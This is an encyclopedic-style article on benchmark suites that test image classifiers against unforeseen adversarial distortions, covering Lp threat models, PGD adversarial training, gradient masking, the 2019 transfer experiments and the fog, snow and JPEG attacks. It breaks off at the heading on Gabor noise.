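# Benchmark suites of unforeseen adversarial distortions for image classifiers

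## Adversarial examples, Lp limits and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda". ImageNet-UA and CIFAR-10-UA are benchmark suites for these programs. Each combines a collection of attacks, which alter test images to make the classifier mislabel them, with a rule for turning the results into a single score. The attacks are called held-out, or unforeseen, because developers may test a model on them but should keep them out of its training and the design of its defence. Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced the suites in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, revised in 2020 and 2023), in response to the way researchers had tested defences until then.

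### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to those numbers could make a network mislabel a picture. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The team found the change by optimisation, searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness did not come from a quirk of one training run.

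Definitions of adversarial examples differ on whether the change must be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires a small change, whereas Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The suites need something close to the broader definition, since an image full of fog is visibly different from the original. Kang and colleagues require only that a person would still give the altered image its original label.

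CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in its standard version. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each image is a list of 150,528 numbers. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset made by sorting the ImageNet classes by their ID in WordNet, a database of English words, and taking every tenth one. Kang and colleagues used it because training robust models on all of ImageNet took too much computing time. Some early experiments also used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

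### What the attacker may do

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim that a classifier is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

The main distinction in attack goals is between untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model labels a cat as anything but a cat, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives a particular wrong label, such as "dog". Targeted attacks are harder, but they are more informative on ImageNet because its classes include many dog breeds, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The 2020 suite uses targeted attacks.

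The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access and so knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box testing follows an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Capabilities are where the argument lies. An attacker with no limits could replace the photograph altogether, so researchers need some bound on the change. For most of the 2010s they took that bound from the Lp norms, a family of ways to measure the size of a list of numbers. Write δ for the list of changes to an image's values. Then

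- the L∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign;
- the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign.

An Lp attack adds to an image a change δ whose Lp norm is at most some number ε, the distortion size. For an image of just four values and δ = (3, −4, 0, 0), the L∞ norm is 4, the L2 norm is 5 and the L1 norm is 7. The choice of norm matters a good deal for a real image. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 color photograph by 1 produces a change with an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388. If only one value changes, by 255, all three norms are 255. An L∞ limit of 8 therefore allows the uniform brightening but not the single-value change, while an L2 limit of 300 allows only the single-value change.

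Published Lp limits can look inconsistent because pixel values are given on two scales. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many programs divide these by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. All Lp norms shrink by the same factor. An L∞ limit of ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is therefore 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale, and an L2 limit of 127.5 becomes 0.5. The 2019 and 2020 work behind the suites uses the 0 to 255 scale for its Lp limits. For other distortions, ε has different units, so an ε of 8 for one cannot be compared with an ε of 8 for another.

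### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Given a limit, how does an attacker find the worst change inside it? The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both attack and defence. For an L∞ limit, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

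Here *x* is the original image, *x^t* the altered image after *t* steps, *y* the correct label and θ the network's parameters. The loss *L* grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Its gradient ∇ₓL measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Each value therefore moves up or down by the step size α, and the projection Π returns any value outside the allowed set 𝒮 to the nearest permitted point. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If it is at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. The attacker usually begins at a random point inside the limit and repeats the step tens of times. A targeted attack replaces *y* with the chosen wrong label and reduces the loss instead.

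Mądry and colleagues then turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on unaltered images. They looked for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of training images, and δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th of them. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels. This procedure is called adversarial training, and a model trained this way with an Lp attack is called an Lp-trained model.

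The results were a real advance but far from a solution. Mądry and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ limit of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly, was 87.3%. Its adversarial accuracy, the share it labelled correctly under attack, was 45.8% against 20-step PGD with the same limit. The same architecture with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, about eight points higher. Adversarial training also took roughly eight times the computation, because the seven attack steps added seven gradient computations to every parameter update. Networks that were too small for adversarial training learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

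Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence rather than proof, and it applies only within the allowed set 𝒮. If the loss is small for every δ in 𝒮, no attack within 𝒮 succeeds, but attacks outside 𝒮 still might. Mądry and colleagues chose L∞ limits as a stand-in for visual similarity and named fuller notions of similarity as an important direction for later research.

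### Gradient masking

Some defences make PGD fail by disrupting the gradient it follows, without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. For instance, a defence might round pixel values before classifying them, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD fails and the model looks robust. Other defences randomise the input at test time, or run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences whose developers claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using attacks that worked around the problem, for example by treating the rounding step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not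 rely on gradient masking, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47%, close to the original figure. Signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks beating many-step attacks, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and attacks with no size limit failing on some images. Because a better attack may lower the measured adversarial accuracy, any benchmark built on gradient attacks gives only an upper bound.

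### Average case and worst case

Images also go wrong without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to measure this. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity each. The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which grows a cloud pattern out of random numbers, and every image gets its own cloud. No step of the process looks at the classifier. The resulting score is an average over corruptions that someone might plausibly meet, or in their notation

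$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

where *f* is the classifier and *c* a corruption drawn from the set *C*.

Adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure, because for each image the attacker searches the permitted changes for one that makes this particular classifier fail. Those changes can look like weather as well as noise. Kang and colleagues took the same diamond-square algorithm and let the attacker choose its parameters by following the classifier's gradient. They report that random fog and snow had little effect on their classifiers, whereas optimised versions produced confident errors, and that light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow. This kind of fog is a distortion in the suites' sense, meaning a family of image changes within which an attacker can optimise.

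Carlini and colleagues argue for testing the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker may find it quickly. If a determined attacker finds no failure, random inputs probably won't cause one either. However, failure under attack does not imply failure in ordinary use. A classifier that fails under optimised fog may still do well on a foggy road, because real fog is not optimised to cause errors.

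### Testing on the attack used in training

By 2019, researchers routinely evaluated a new defence by training a model on L∞ adversarial examples of size 8 and reporting its accuracy against L∞ attacks of the same size. Kang and colleagues object that this gives optimistic results because it assumes that the attacks a model meets in use will be the ones its developer prepared for. The practice continued. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed limits (for L∞, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet) and list it as a strength that these threat models match the ones used to train the submitted models.

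Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a defence should stay within the threat model its developers stated. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, fooling the model with another kind of change does not refute the paper. This seems right as a rule for judging whether a claim is true, but it doesn't settle how useful the claim is to someone who wants to use the model. Carlini and colleagues also describe tests outside the stated threat model as important and useful research. There was already reason to expect adversarially trained models to do badly on such tests. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, summarises several studies as finding that PGD adversarial training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training.

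### Early doubts about Lp limits

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automated copyright filter, and the viewers do not mind odd cropping or a strange border. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Yet in nearly every defence paper they surveyed, the attacker could only add an Lp-limited change to an image drawn at random from the data.

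Some researchers also doubted that Lp norms match how people perceive differences between images. People don't notice when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in every Lp norm. One image can look identical to the original while another at the same L2 distance looks ruined. Raising the limit ε doesn't help, because a limit large enough to allow the one-pixel shift also allows obvious changes.

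Kang and colleagues add that attackers adapt, and give the example of ad-blockers that learn to recognise one generation of ads, after which advertisers perturb the pixels of the next. They cite *AdVersarial* by Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), who fooled seven visual ad-detectors with altered ads, logos and page content, at success rates of 100%. However, Tramèr and colleagues devised these pixel attacks themselves. The arms race they document in the wild concerned the code of web pages, for instance Facebook disguising the markup behind its "Sponsored" label. They also say explicitly that ad-blocking fits the standard threat model of imperceptible changes perfectly, because a website's visitors should not notice the tampering. The ad-blocker example is therefore good evidence that attackers change their methods when a defence improves, but poor evidence that small-perturbation limits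 are unrealistic.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) gave the most concrete evidence in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, where an attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width and height. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them fooled the model. People easily recognise a car tilted by 30 degrees, but an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model fell from 80.2% accuracy to 6.0%, close to the 2.8% of an ordinary model. On MNIST, the L∞-trained model fell from 98.7% to 1.2%, while the ordinary one kept 26.0%. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation with gradient steps instead of trying the whole grid, the same L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model appeared to keep 33.2%, so gradient search alone can make a model look more robust than it is. The clustering that Mądry and colleagues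 saw inside the L∞ limit does not hold for every kind of change.

Carlini and colleagues concede most of this. They call the Lp threat model highly limited and say that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They argue, however, that a model that cannot withstand small Lp changes will almost certainly not withstand a less restricted attacker either, so the well-defined problem is worth solving first. On that view an Lp score is a minimum requirement, and the MNIST figures suggest that a model can meet it while becoming worse at something else.

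## The 2019 experiments on whether robustness carries over between distortions

The rotation results left open whether L∞ training fails on one unusual kind of distortion or on most kinds that the developer did not prepare for. In the spring of 2019, two teams each studied this more systematically by training a series of classifiers, each on a single type of attack, and testing every classifier on the other types as well.

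### Five types of attack on ImageNet-100

The five researchers behind the suites published their first study in May 2019. They ran 32 attacks against ResNet-50 networks (a common 50-layer design) that they had adversarially trained on ImageNet-100. The five attack types were L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic. A JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent the picture, rather than changing the pixels directly. An elastic attack warps the picture by shifting pixels, and ε limits how far they move.

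Kang and colleagues published a larger version of the experiment that August and described their procedure in detail. For every training image, they picked a random wrong label as the target and a random attack size between 0 and the limit ε. Attacks ran for 10 optimisation steps in training (30 for the elastic attack, which is harder to optimise) and 200 in testing. Because the training sizes were random, most training attacks were well below the limit, so the best defence against attacks of a certain size was usually a network trained with a larger limit.

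The May study found that training on elastic warping with ε of 4 or more raised accuracy against elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types, so a defence can do harm outside its own threat model. It also found that L2 training was weakly better than L∞ training, even though the field had mostly settled on L∞. Whether robustness seems to carry over also depends on the distortion sizes the tester chooses, which an appendix showed by drawing conclusions from a narrower range of sizes.

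The August paper has a clear case of the same problem. Kang and colleagues tested their L∞-trained models against L2 attacks and plotted the results over two restricted ranges of ε. L∞ training seemed to help on one range and hurt on the other. A likely reason is that light training is enough against weak attacks, so heavier training only reduces clean accuracy, whereas strong attacks require heavy training. Someone who tests at a single size sees only one of these effects and may assume it holds at every size.

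### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh had posted *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* a few days earlier, in April 2019. They asked why robustness to one type of change so often fails to carry over to another, and whether training could make one model robust to both. They began with an artificial task simple enough for a proof.

In this task the label *y* is +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature x₀, which equals *y* with some high probability and −*y* otherwise, and *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *y*η and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. One weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all of them can predict it accurately. With 3,072 weak features (as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values) and α = 3, η is about 0.054, and the sign of the sum gives the right label more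 than 99% of the time.

An L∞ attack of size 2η, here about 0.11, can shift every weak feature from mean *y*η to mean −*y*η, so that the weak features all point to the wrong label, while hardly changing x₀. An L1 attack of size 2 can instead flip x₀ and leave the weak features alone. An example of class +1 after the L∞ attack and an example of class −1 after the L1 attack therefore both have a strong feature that looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1. They follow exactly the same distribution, so a classifier that tends to get one right must tend to get the other wrong.

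Tramèr and Boneh make this exact. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and *q* the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature looks like −1 and the weak ones like +1. With both labels equally common, the accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\text{Acc}_{\infty}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q),\qquad \text{Acc}_{1}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+q-p)$$

These always add up to 1. Since the attacker might do even better with other changes, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attack types, and a classifier that always answers +1 reaches 50%. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a slightly weaker result for L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, where the spatial attacker hides x₀ among the weak features by moving it to another position.

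It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof does show that the conflict can come from the task itself, since no better training method or larger network would remove it in the artificial task.

### Training one model on several distortions

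For real images, Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of extending adversarial training. Both attack each training image with every type of attack, but the "max" strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them. On CIFAR-10 they used the wide network of Mądry and colleagues with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 2000/255, on the 0 to 1 scale. To measure accuracy, they ran several attacks of each type on 1,000 test images, with up to 20 restarts, and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. In the last column below, the attacker can choose the better of the two types for each image.

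| CIFAR-10 model trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Against L∞ (%) | Against L1 (%) | Against either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Both jointly trained models did better against the choice of attacks than either specialist. A model that matched each specialist on its own attack could reach 66.2% in the last column, and the best jointly trained model reached 61.1%, a far milder trade-off than the 50% ceiling of the artificial task. L1 training gave substantial robustness to L∞ attacks, but L∞ training gave little to L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh used only one size per attack, and half the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10, so the May study's warning about narrow ranges applies to these figures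 too.

Robustness carried over less between L∞ noise and rotations. The L∞-trained model had 8.9% accuracy against rotations and shifts, and the rotation-trained model had 82.5% against its own attack but 0.0% against L∞ noise. The "max" model reached 65.7% when the attacker could choose either attack. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send images with black edges to the rotation-trained model and the rest to the L∞-trained model. This would average about 77% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the "avg" model, which trained on both and could in principle have learned the same rule.

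The results were worse on MNIST. Models trained separately against each attack type kept 91.1% accuracy against L∞, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best model trained on all three kept only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of this to gradient masking. Their L∞-trained model seemed to resist L2 attacks, with 78.1% accuracy against PGD, but its accuracy fell to 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the model returns, not its gradients.

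They found the cause in the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, exactly the L∞ limit used in training. Most MNIST pixels are black background with value 0, so an L∞ attack can't raise them above this threshold. An L2 attack can, because it may change a few pixels by a large amount, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't determine which pixels to raise. More steps and restarts don't help. The jointly trained models learned the same kind of threshold. This was an unwelcome finding because adversarial training with PGD was thought to avoid gradient masking.

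On the CIFAR-10 models, by contrast, the gradient-free L1 attack was much weaker than the gradient-based ones, as it should be when gradients are informative. Photographs aren't mostly pure black, which suggests that this problem affects the ImageNet-100 results less.

A model that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them, so even a complete list of known distortions would not cover every attack that can be built from them. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with attackers who split the budget between two types, for example by combining a small rotation with reduced L∞ noise. Against the "max" models, mixing L∞ noise and rotation cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise did little more damage than the two attacks did separately (58.0% accuracy instead of 61.1%).

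Kang and colleagues tried joint training on ImageNet-100 in their August paper, using the "max" strategy. At small sizes it worked, with accuracies slightly below those of separate training. At larger sizes the networks overfitted, which means that they did well on their training images and badly on new ones. A network trained on L∞ attacks up to 8 and elastic attacks up to 4 had about 90% accuracy on attacked training images of both types. On attacked validation images it had 35% against L∞ and 74% against elastic attacks in one run, and 47% and 44% in another run that differed only in its random starting point. Separate training gave 74% and 76%. For L∞ attacks up to 16 with L1 attacks up to 612,000, the figures fell to between 16% and 24%, compared with 63% and 59% for separate training. (An L1 limit of 612,000 sounds huge, but spread over a whole image it comes to a change of about 4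 per value.)

A larger network, ResNet-101, gained only a few points. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that their jointly trained CIFAR-10 models, which also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, were memorising images because the models could not find features robust to both attacks. Joint training also takes more computation, because each extra attack type adds its own steps to every update. Kang and colleagues point out that even if joint training worked, it isn't clear that it would protect against a third type of attack that differs from both.

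### The August 2019 release

On 22 August 2019, OpenAI, where part of the work was done, announced the first version of the benchmark. By then the experiment had grown to 87 adversarially trained models and 87 attacks, drawn from ten distortions. Kang and colleagues justified the work by pointing to attacks that a designer might not foresee, such as printed eyeglasses that fool face recognition and stickers that fool object classifiers. They proposed a three-step method.

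1. Test the model on varied distortions that do not resemble the ones used in training.
2. Choose a wide range of sizes for each distortion, and set that range with the help of strongly defended models.
3. Compare the result with that of models trained on the very attack in question.

The second step takes into account that an attacker with a large budget may need only a little of it to fool an undefended network, leaving the image almost unchanged. The same attack on a strongly defended network visibly wrecks the image, so testing only on an ordinary network underestimates how much the attack can distort. Kang and colleagues say that the smallest distortion size should be one that adversarial training handles almost without loss. The largest should either substantially reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained models or produce images that confuse people.

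For the third step, Kang and colleagues introduced a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which compares a model's accuracy against an attack with that of models trained on the attack. A score near 100 means that the model is about as accurate as one whose developer knew the attack in advance. Few models scored that high. Adversarially trained models had low scores on several distortions that they had not trained on, and Kang and colleagues got a high score against fog only by training on fog.

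The release illustrates the danger with a graph of L∞ hardening. As the L∞ limit used in training goes up, accuracy against both L∞ and L1 attacks rises at first. Past a certain point, accuracy against L1 attacks falls while accuracy against L∞ attacks stays about the same, so a developer who tests only on L∞ attacks would miss the decline. Kang and colleagues explain that L∞ accuracy peaks at a training limit of 8 because that is enough to resist the attack, and further hardening only lowers clean accuracy. Lower clean accuracy may also explain some of the L1 decline, since a model that misclassifies more ordinary images will also misclassify more attacked ones. The graph does not separate this effect from the kind of conflict between features that Tramèr and Boneh described.

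### Which attacks to hold out

Kang and colleagues suggested L1, L2-JPEG (a JPEG attack with an L2 limit), elastic and fog attacks as a first held-out set. To find distortions that give different information, they took the models trained on neither attack in each pair and checked whether those that scored well against one also scored well against the other. Scores against the three Lp attacks were highly correlated among models trained on other distortions, so testing such a model on L2 after L∞ adds little. Scores against fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes) were also correlated with one another, even though these distortions look nothing alike. Elastic and fog attacks had low correlations with the Lp attacks and with each other.

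The choice is based on little data, since each correlation comes from just seven models, all adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The attacks might rank differently against another kind of defence. Kang and colleagues called the set a starting point.

The 2019 experiments also tested whether accuracy on random corruptions, which other researchers had proposed as an easy indicator of adversarial robustness, could replace testing on attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, adversarial training on small distortions generally raised average accuracy, but training on larger ones often lowered it. Heavier training on adversarial JPEG changes improved accuracy against those changes but reduced it on ordinary JPEG compression, where the models still did better than normally trained ones. On random fog, brightness and contrast changes, almost every adversarially trained model did worse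 than an undefended one. Accuracy on random corruptions is therefore a poor substitute for testing on the attacks themselves.

The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kang and colleagues were not confident that PGD comes close to the worst case for the elastic, fog, Gabor and snow attacks. They cite an L∞-trained MNIST model that seemed to resist L2 attacks until someone ran a million PGD steps against it. Their own results changed little between 50 and 200 steps, which is reassuring but, given the MNIST result, not conclusive. They warn that if many models break only under much longer attacks, robustness may carry over even less than their figures show.

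Kang and colleagues optimised their L1 attack with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way towards the best point in the allowed set at each step and avoids the difficult projection that PGD needs. Tramèr and Boneh found the May study's version of this attack far less effective than their own L1 attack on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They attribute this to its step size, which shrinks so quickly that the first few steps largely decide where the attack ends up. The August paper kept that step schedule, so its accuracies against L1 attacks are probably too high.

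Testing a model against one attack at one size on ImageNet-100 took about an hour on a single graphics processor, while training a model adversarially took at least 192 processor-hours. Running the four suggested attacks at six sizes each takes about 24 hours. Kang, Sun and colleagues released code for all ten attacks in *advex-uar*, along with trained models and recommended sizes for ImageNet-100. For CIFAR-10 they recommended sizes for only six attacks, including only L1 and elastic from the suggested four.

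## The six distortions of the 2020 suite and why they were chosen

The starting set that Kang and colleagues proposed in August 2019 contained L1, L2-JPEG, elastic and fog attacks. The 2020 suite has six attacks. It keeps L1, elastic and fog, adds snow and Gabor noise, and changes the JPEG attack's limit from L2 to L∞. The attacks produce very different images, but five of them use the same method, and the L1 attack differs mainly in how it searches for the worst change.

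### The shared recipe

In an Lp attack, the attacker changes the pixel values directly. In a fog or elastic attack, a fixed program *A* takes the original image *x* and a list of parameters δ and produces the altered image. The attacker adjusts only the parameters. Kang and colleagues write this as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

with *p* = ∞ or *p* = 2. In the elastic attack δ determines how far parts of the picture move, and in the snow attack it determines how bright the flakes are. The limit ε applies to these parameters rather than to the pixels, which is why its units differ from one distortion to the next. An ordinary Lp attack is the special case *A*(*x*, δ) = *x* + δ.

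For the recipe to work, *A* must be differentiable, which roughly means that a small change to a parameter changes the image smoothly. The attacker can then use the chain rule to work out how the loss depends on each parameter:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_j}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{\text{adv},i}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{\text{adv},i}}{\partial \delta_j}$$

Suppose one snowflake covers three pixels, and raising its parameter by 1 brightens each of them by 0.5. If the loss changes by −0.02, −0.05 and +0.01 per unit of extra brightness in the three pixels, the gradient for the flake is 0.5 × (−0.02 − 0.05 + 0.01) = −0.03. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to lower the loss on the chosen wrong label, so they make this flake brighter.

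The attacker then runs PGD on δ. At each iteration, they take a step, move any parameter outside the limit back to it and redraw the image. This takes little more computation than an Lp attack, because running *A* forwards and backwards takes much less than running a whole neural network.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (May 2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues set the step size to ε divided by the square root of the number of steps. With 50 steps, each parameter moves by about ε/7 at a time, so it can cross the whole allowed range about three times. They took this rule from the theory of convex functions, where such a step size is optimal. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so here the rule is only a sensible guess.

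### JPEG

JPEG is a common file format for photographs. A program that saves an image in this format goes through four steps.

1. It converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually also halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which turns the 64 values of a block into 64 coefficients. One coefficient stands for the block's average, and each of the others for the strength of a particular pattern of stripes or checks, from coarse to fine.
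4. It divides each coefficient by a fixed number, the quantisation step, and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns generally have larger steps, so most of their coefficients become 0 and the file stays small.

The JPEG attacker changes the coefficients. The limit in the May study is

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where JPEG(*x*) is the list of coefficients of *x*. PGD starts from a random point within this limit and adjusts the coefficients, and a program then converts them back into pixels. With half-size colour channels, a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 pixel values but only 75,264 coefficients. Many images therefore share the same coefficients, and the program has to pick one of them when it converts back.

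For example, if all 64 brightness values in a block are 150, JPEG first subtracts 128, leaving 22 for each. The first coefficient is eight times the average, or 176, and the other 63 are 0 because the block is uniform. With a quantisation step of 16, the first coefficient is stored as 176/16 = 11.

Suppose the attacker can change each stored value by at most 1. Raising the 11 to 12 gives a coefficient of 192 and an average of 24, so the block brightens from 150 to 152. If the quantisation step for the finest vertical stripes is 61, raising their value from 0 to 1 changes the block's eight columns by about +2, −6, +9, −11, +11, −9, +6 and −2. The same limit therefore allows both a brightening that hardly anyone would notice and stripes that would exceed an L∞ limit of 8 on the pixels. The attacker can change all 64 values at once, and the changes add up.

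Rounding gets in the way of PGD, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value where it was and the gradient is zero. Kang and colleagues borrow their way around this from Shin and Song (2017), whose *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* is about adversarial examples that survive compression. Shin and Song replace rounding with a function that has a useful slope:

$$r(z)=\lfloor z\rceil+(z-\lfloor z\rceil)^3$$

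Here ⌊*z*⌉ is *z* rounded to the nearest whole number. At *z* = 11.4, ordinary rounding gives 11 with a slope of 0. The replacement gives 11.064 with a slope of 0.48, so the attacker can tell which way to move the coefficient.

Kang and colleagues also released versions of the attack with L2 and L1 limits on the coefficients.

### Fog

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which computer graphics programmers use to draw clouds and mountains. The algorithm fills in a square grid from coarse to fine, starting with values at the four corners. The centre gets the average of the corners plus a random offset, and the midpoint of each side then gets the average of its neighbours plus its own random offset. This produces four smaller squares, and the algorithm repeats both steps on each with smaller offsets. The large early offsets make broad banks of fog, and the small later ones add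 wisps.

In the fog attack, the attacker chooses the offsets that the algorithm would normally draw at random. Suppose the corners of a grid square have the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so an offset of 0.1 makes the centre 0.6. The midpoint of the side between 0.4 and 0.6 has three neighbours, those two corners and the centre, and their average is 0.533. If the attacker raises the centre's offset by 0.3, the centre rises by 0.3 and the midpoint of every side rises by 0.1. Each value in the grid is an average plus an offset, so the attacker can compute gradients through the whole construction.

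An offset from the first round therefore changes the fog over most of the picture, while one from the last round changes about one pixel. A grid of 256 × 256 points, enough to cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels, takes eight rounds and has about 65,000 offsets. This gives an attacker a great deal of control over where the fog is thick or thin.

### Snow

The snow attack begins with a grid that is zero except for a few entries, one for each flake. Kang and colleagues pass a filter over the grid, which spreads each entry into a small shape, and then optimise the non-zero entries. For example, a filter with three cells on a diagonal, each with a weight of 1/3, turns an entry of 0.9 into a slanted streak of three pixels, each with a brightness of 0.3. A vertical line of cells would make the streak vertical, as if the flake were falling straight down.

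In the 2020 suite, the attacker controls the intensity of the flakes and the direction they fall, whereas the 2023 version of the paper mentions only intensity. The 2020 suite draws the flakes' intensities from an exponential distribution, so most are faint and a few are bright. With a mean of 0.1, for example, about 37% of flakes are brighter than the mean, but only about one in 150 is brighter than 0.5. This looks more like real snowfall than flakes of equal brightness would.

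### What optimisation adds to random weather

The fog and snow in ImageNet-C already looked much like this, and a tester could apply them without any gradients. The difference lies in how the effects of many small choices add up. For small changes, the effect of the parameters on the loss is roughly

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\,\delta_j$$

where *g_j* is the gradient for parameter *j*. Suppose all *n* gradients have the same size *c* and every parameter sits at +ε or −ε. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about *c*ε√*n*, as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. If the attacker picks every sign, the total is *c*ε*n*. With 10,000 parameters the attacker's effect is 100 times as large.

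Real networks are not linear over changes of this size, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it fits the measurements. Kang and colleagues report that unoptimised versions of their 2023 attacks lower accuracy moderately, about as much as ordinary corruptions do, while the optimised versions lower it a lot. Models that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do well on the unoptimised versions. Under the optimised versions, the pattern of strong and weak models looks more like the one under Lp attacks.

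*Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* concludes, in a related criticism, that researchers had overestimated defences against weather, partly because many tests used random perturbations, which do not measure worst-case performance.

### Gabor noise

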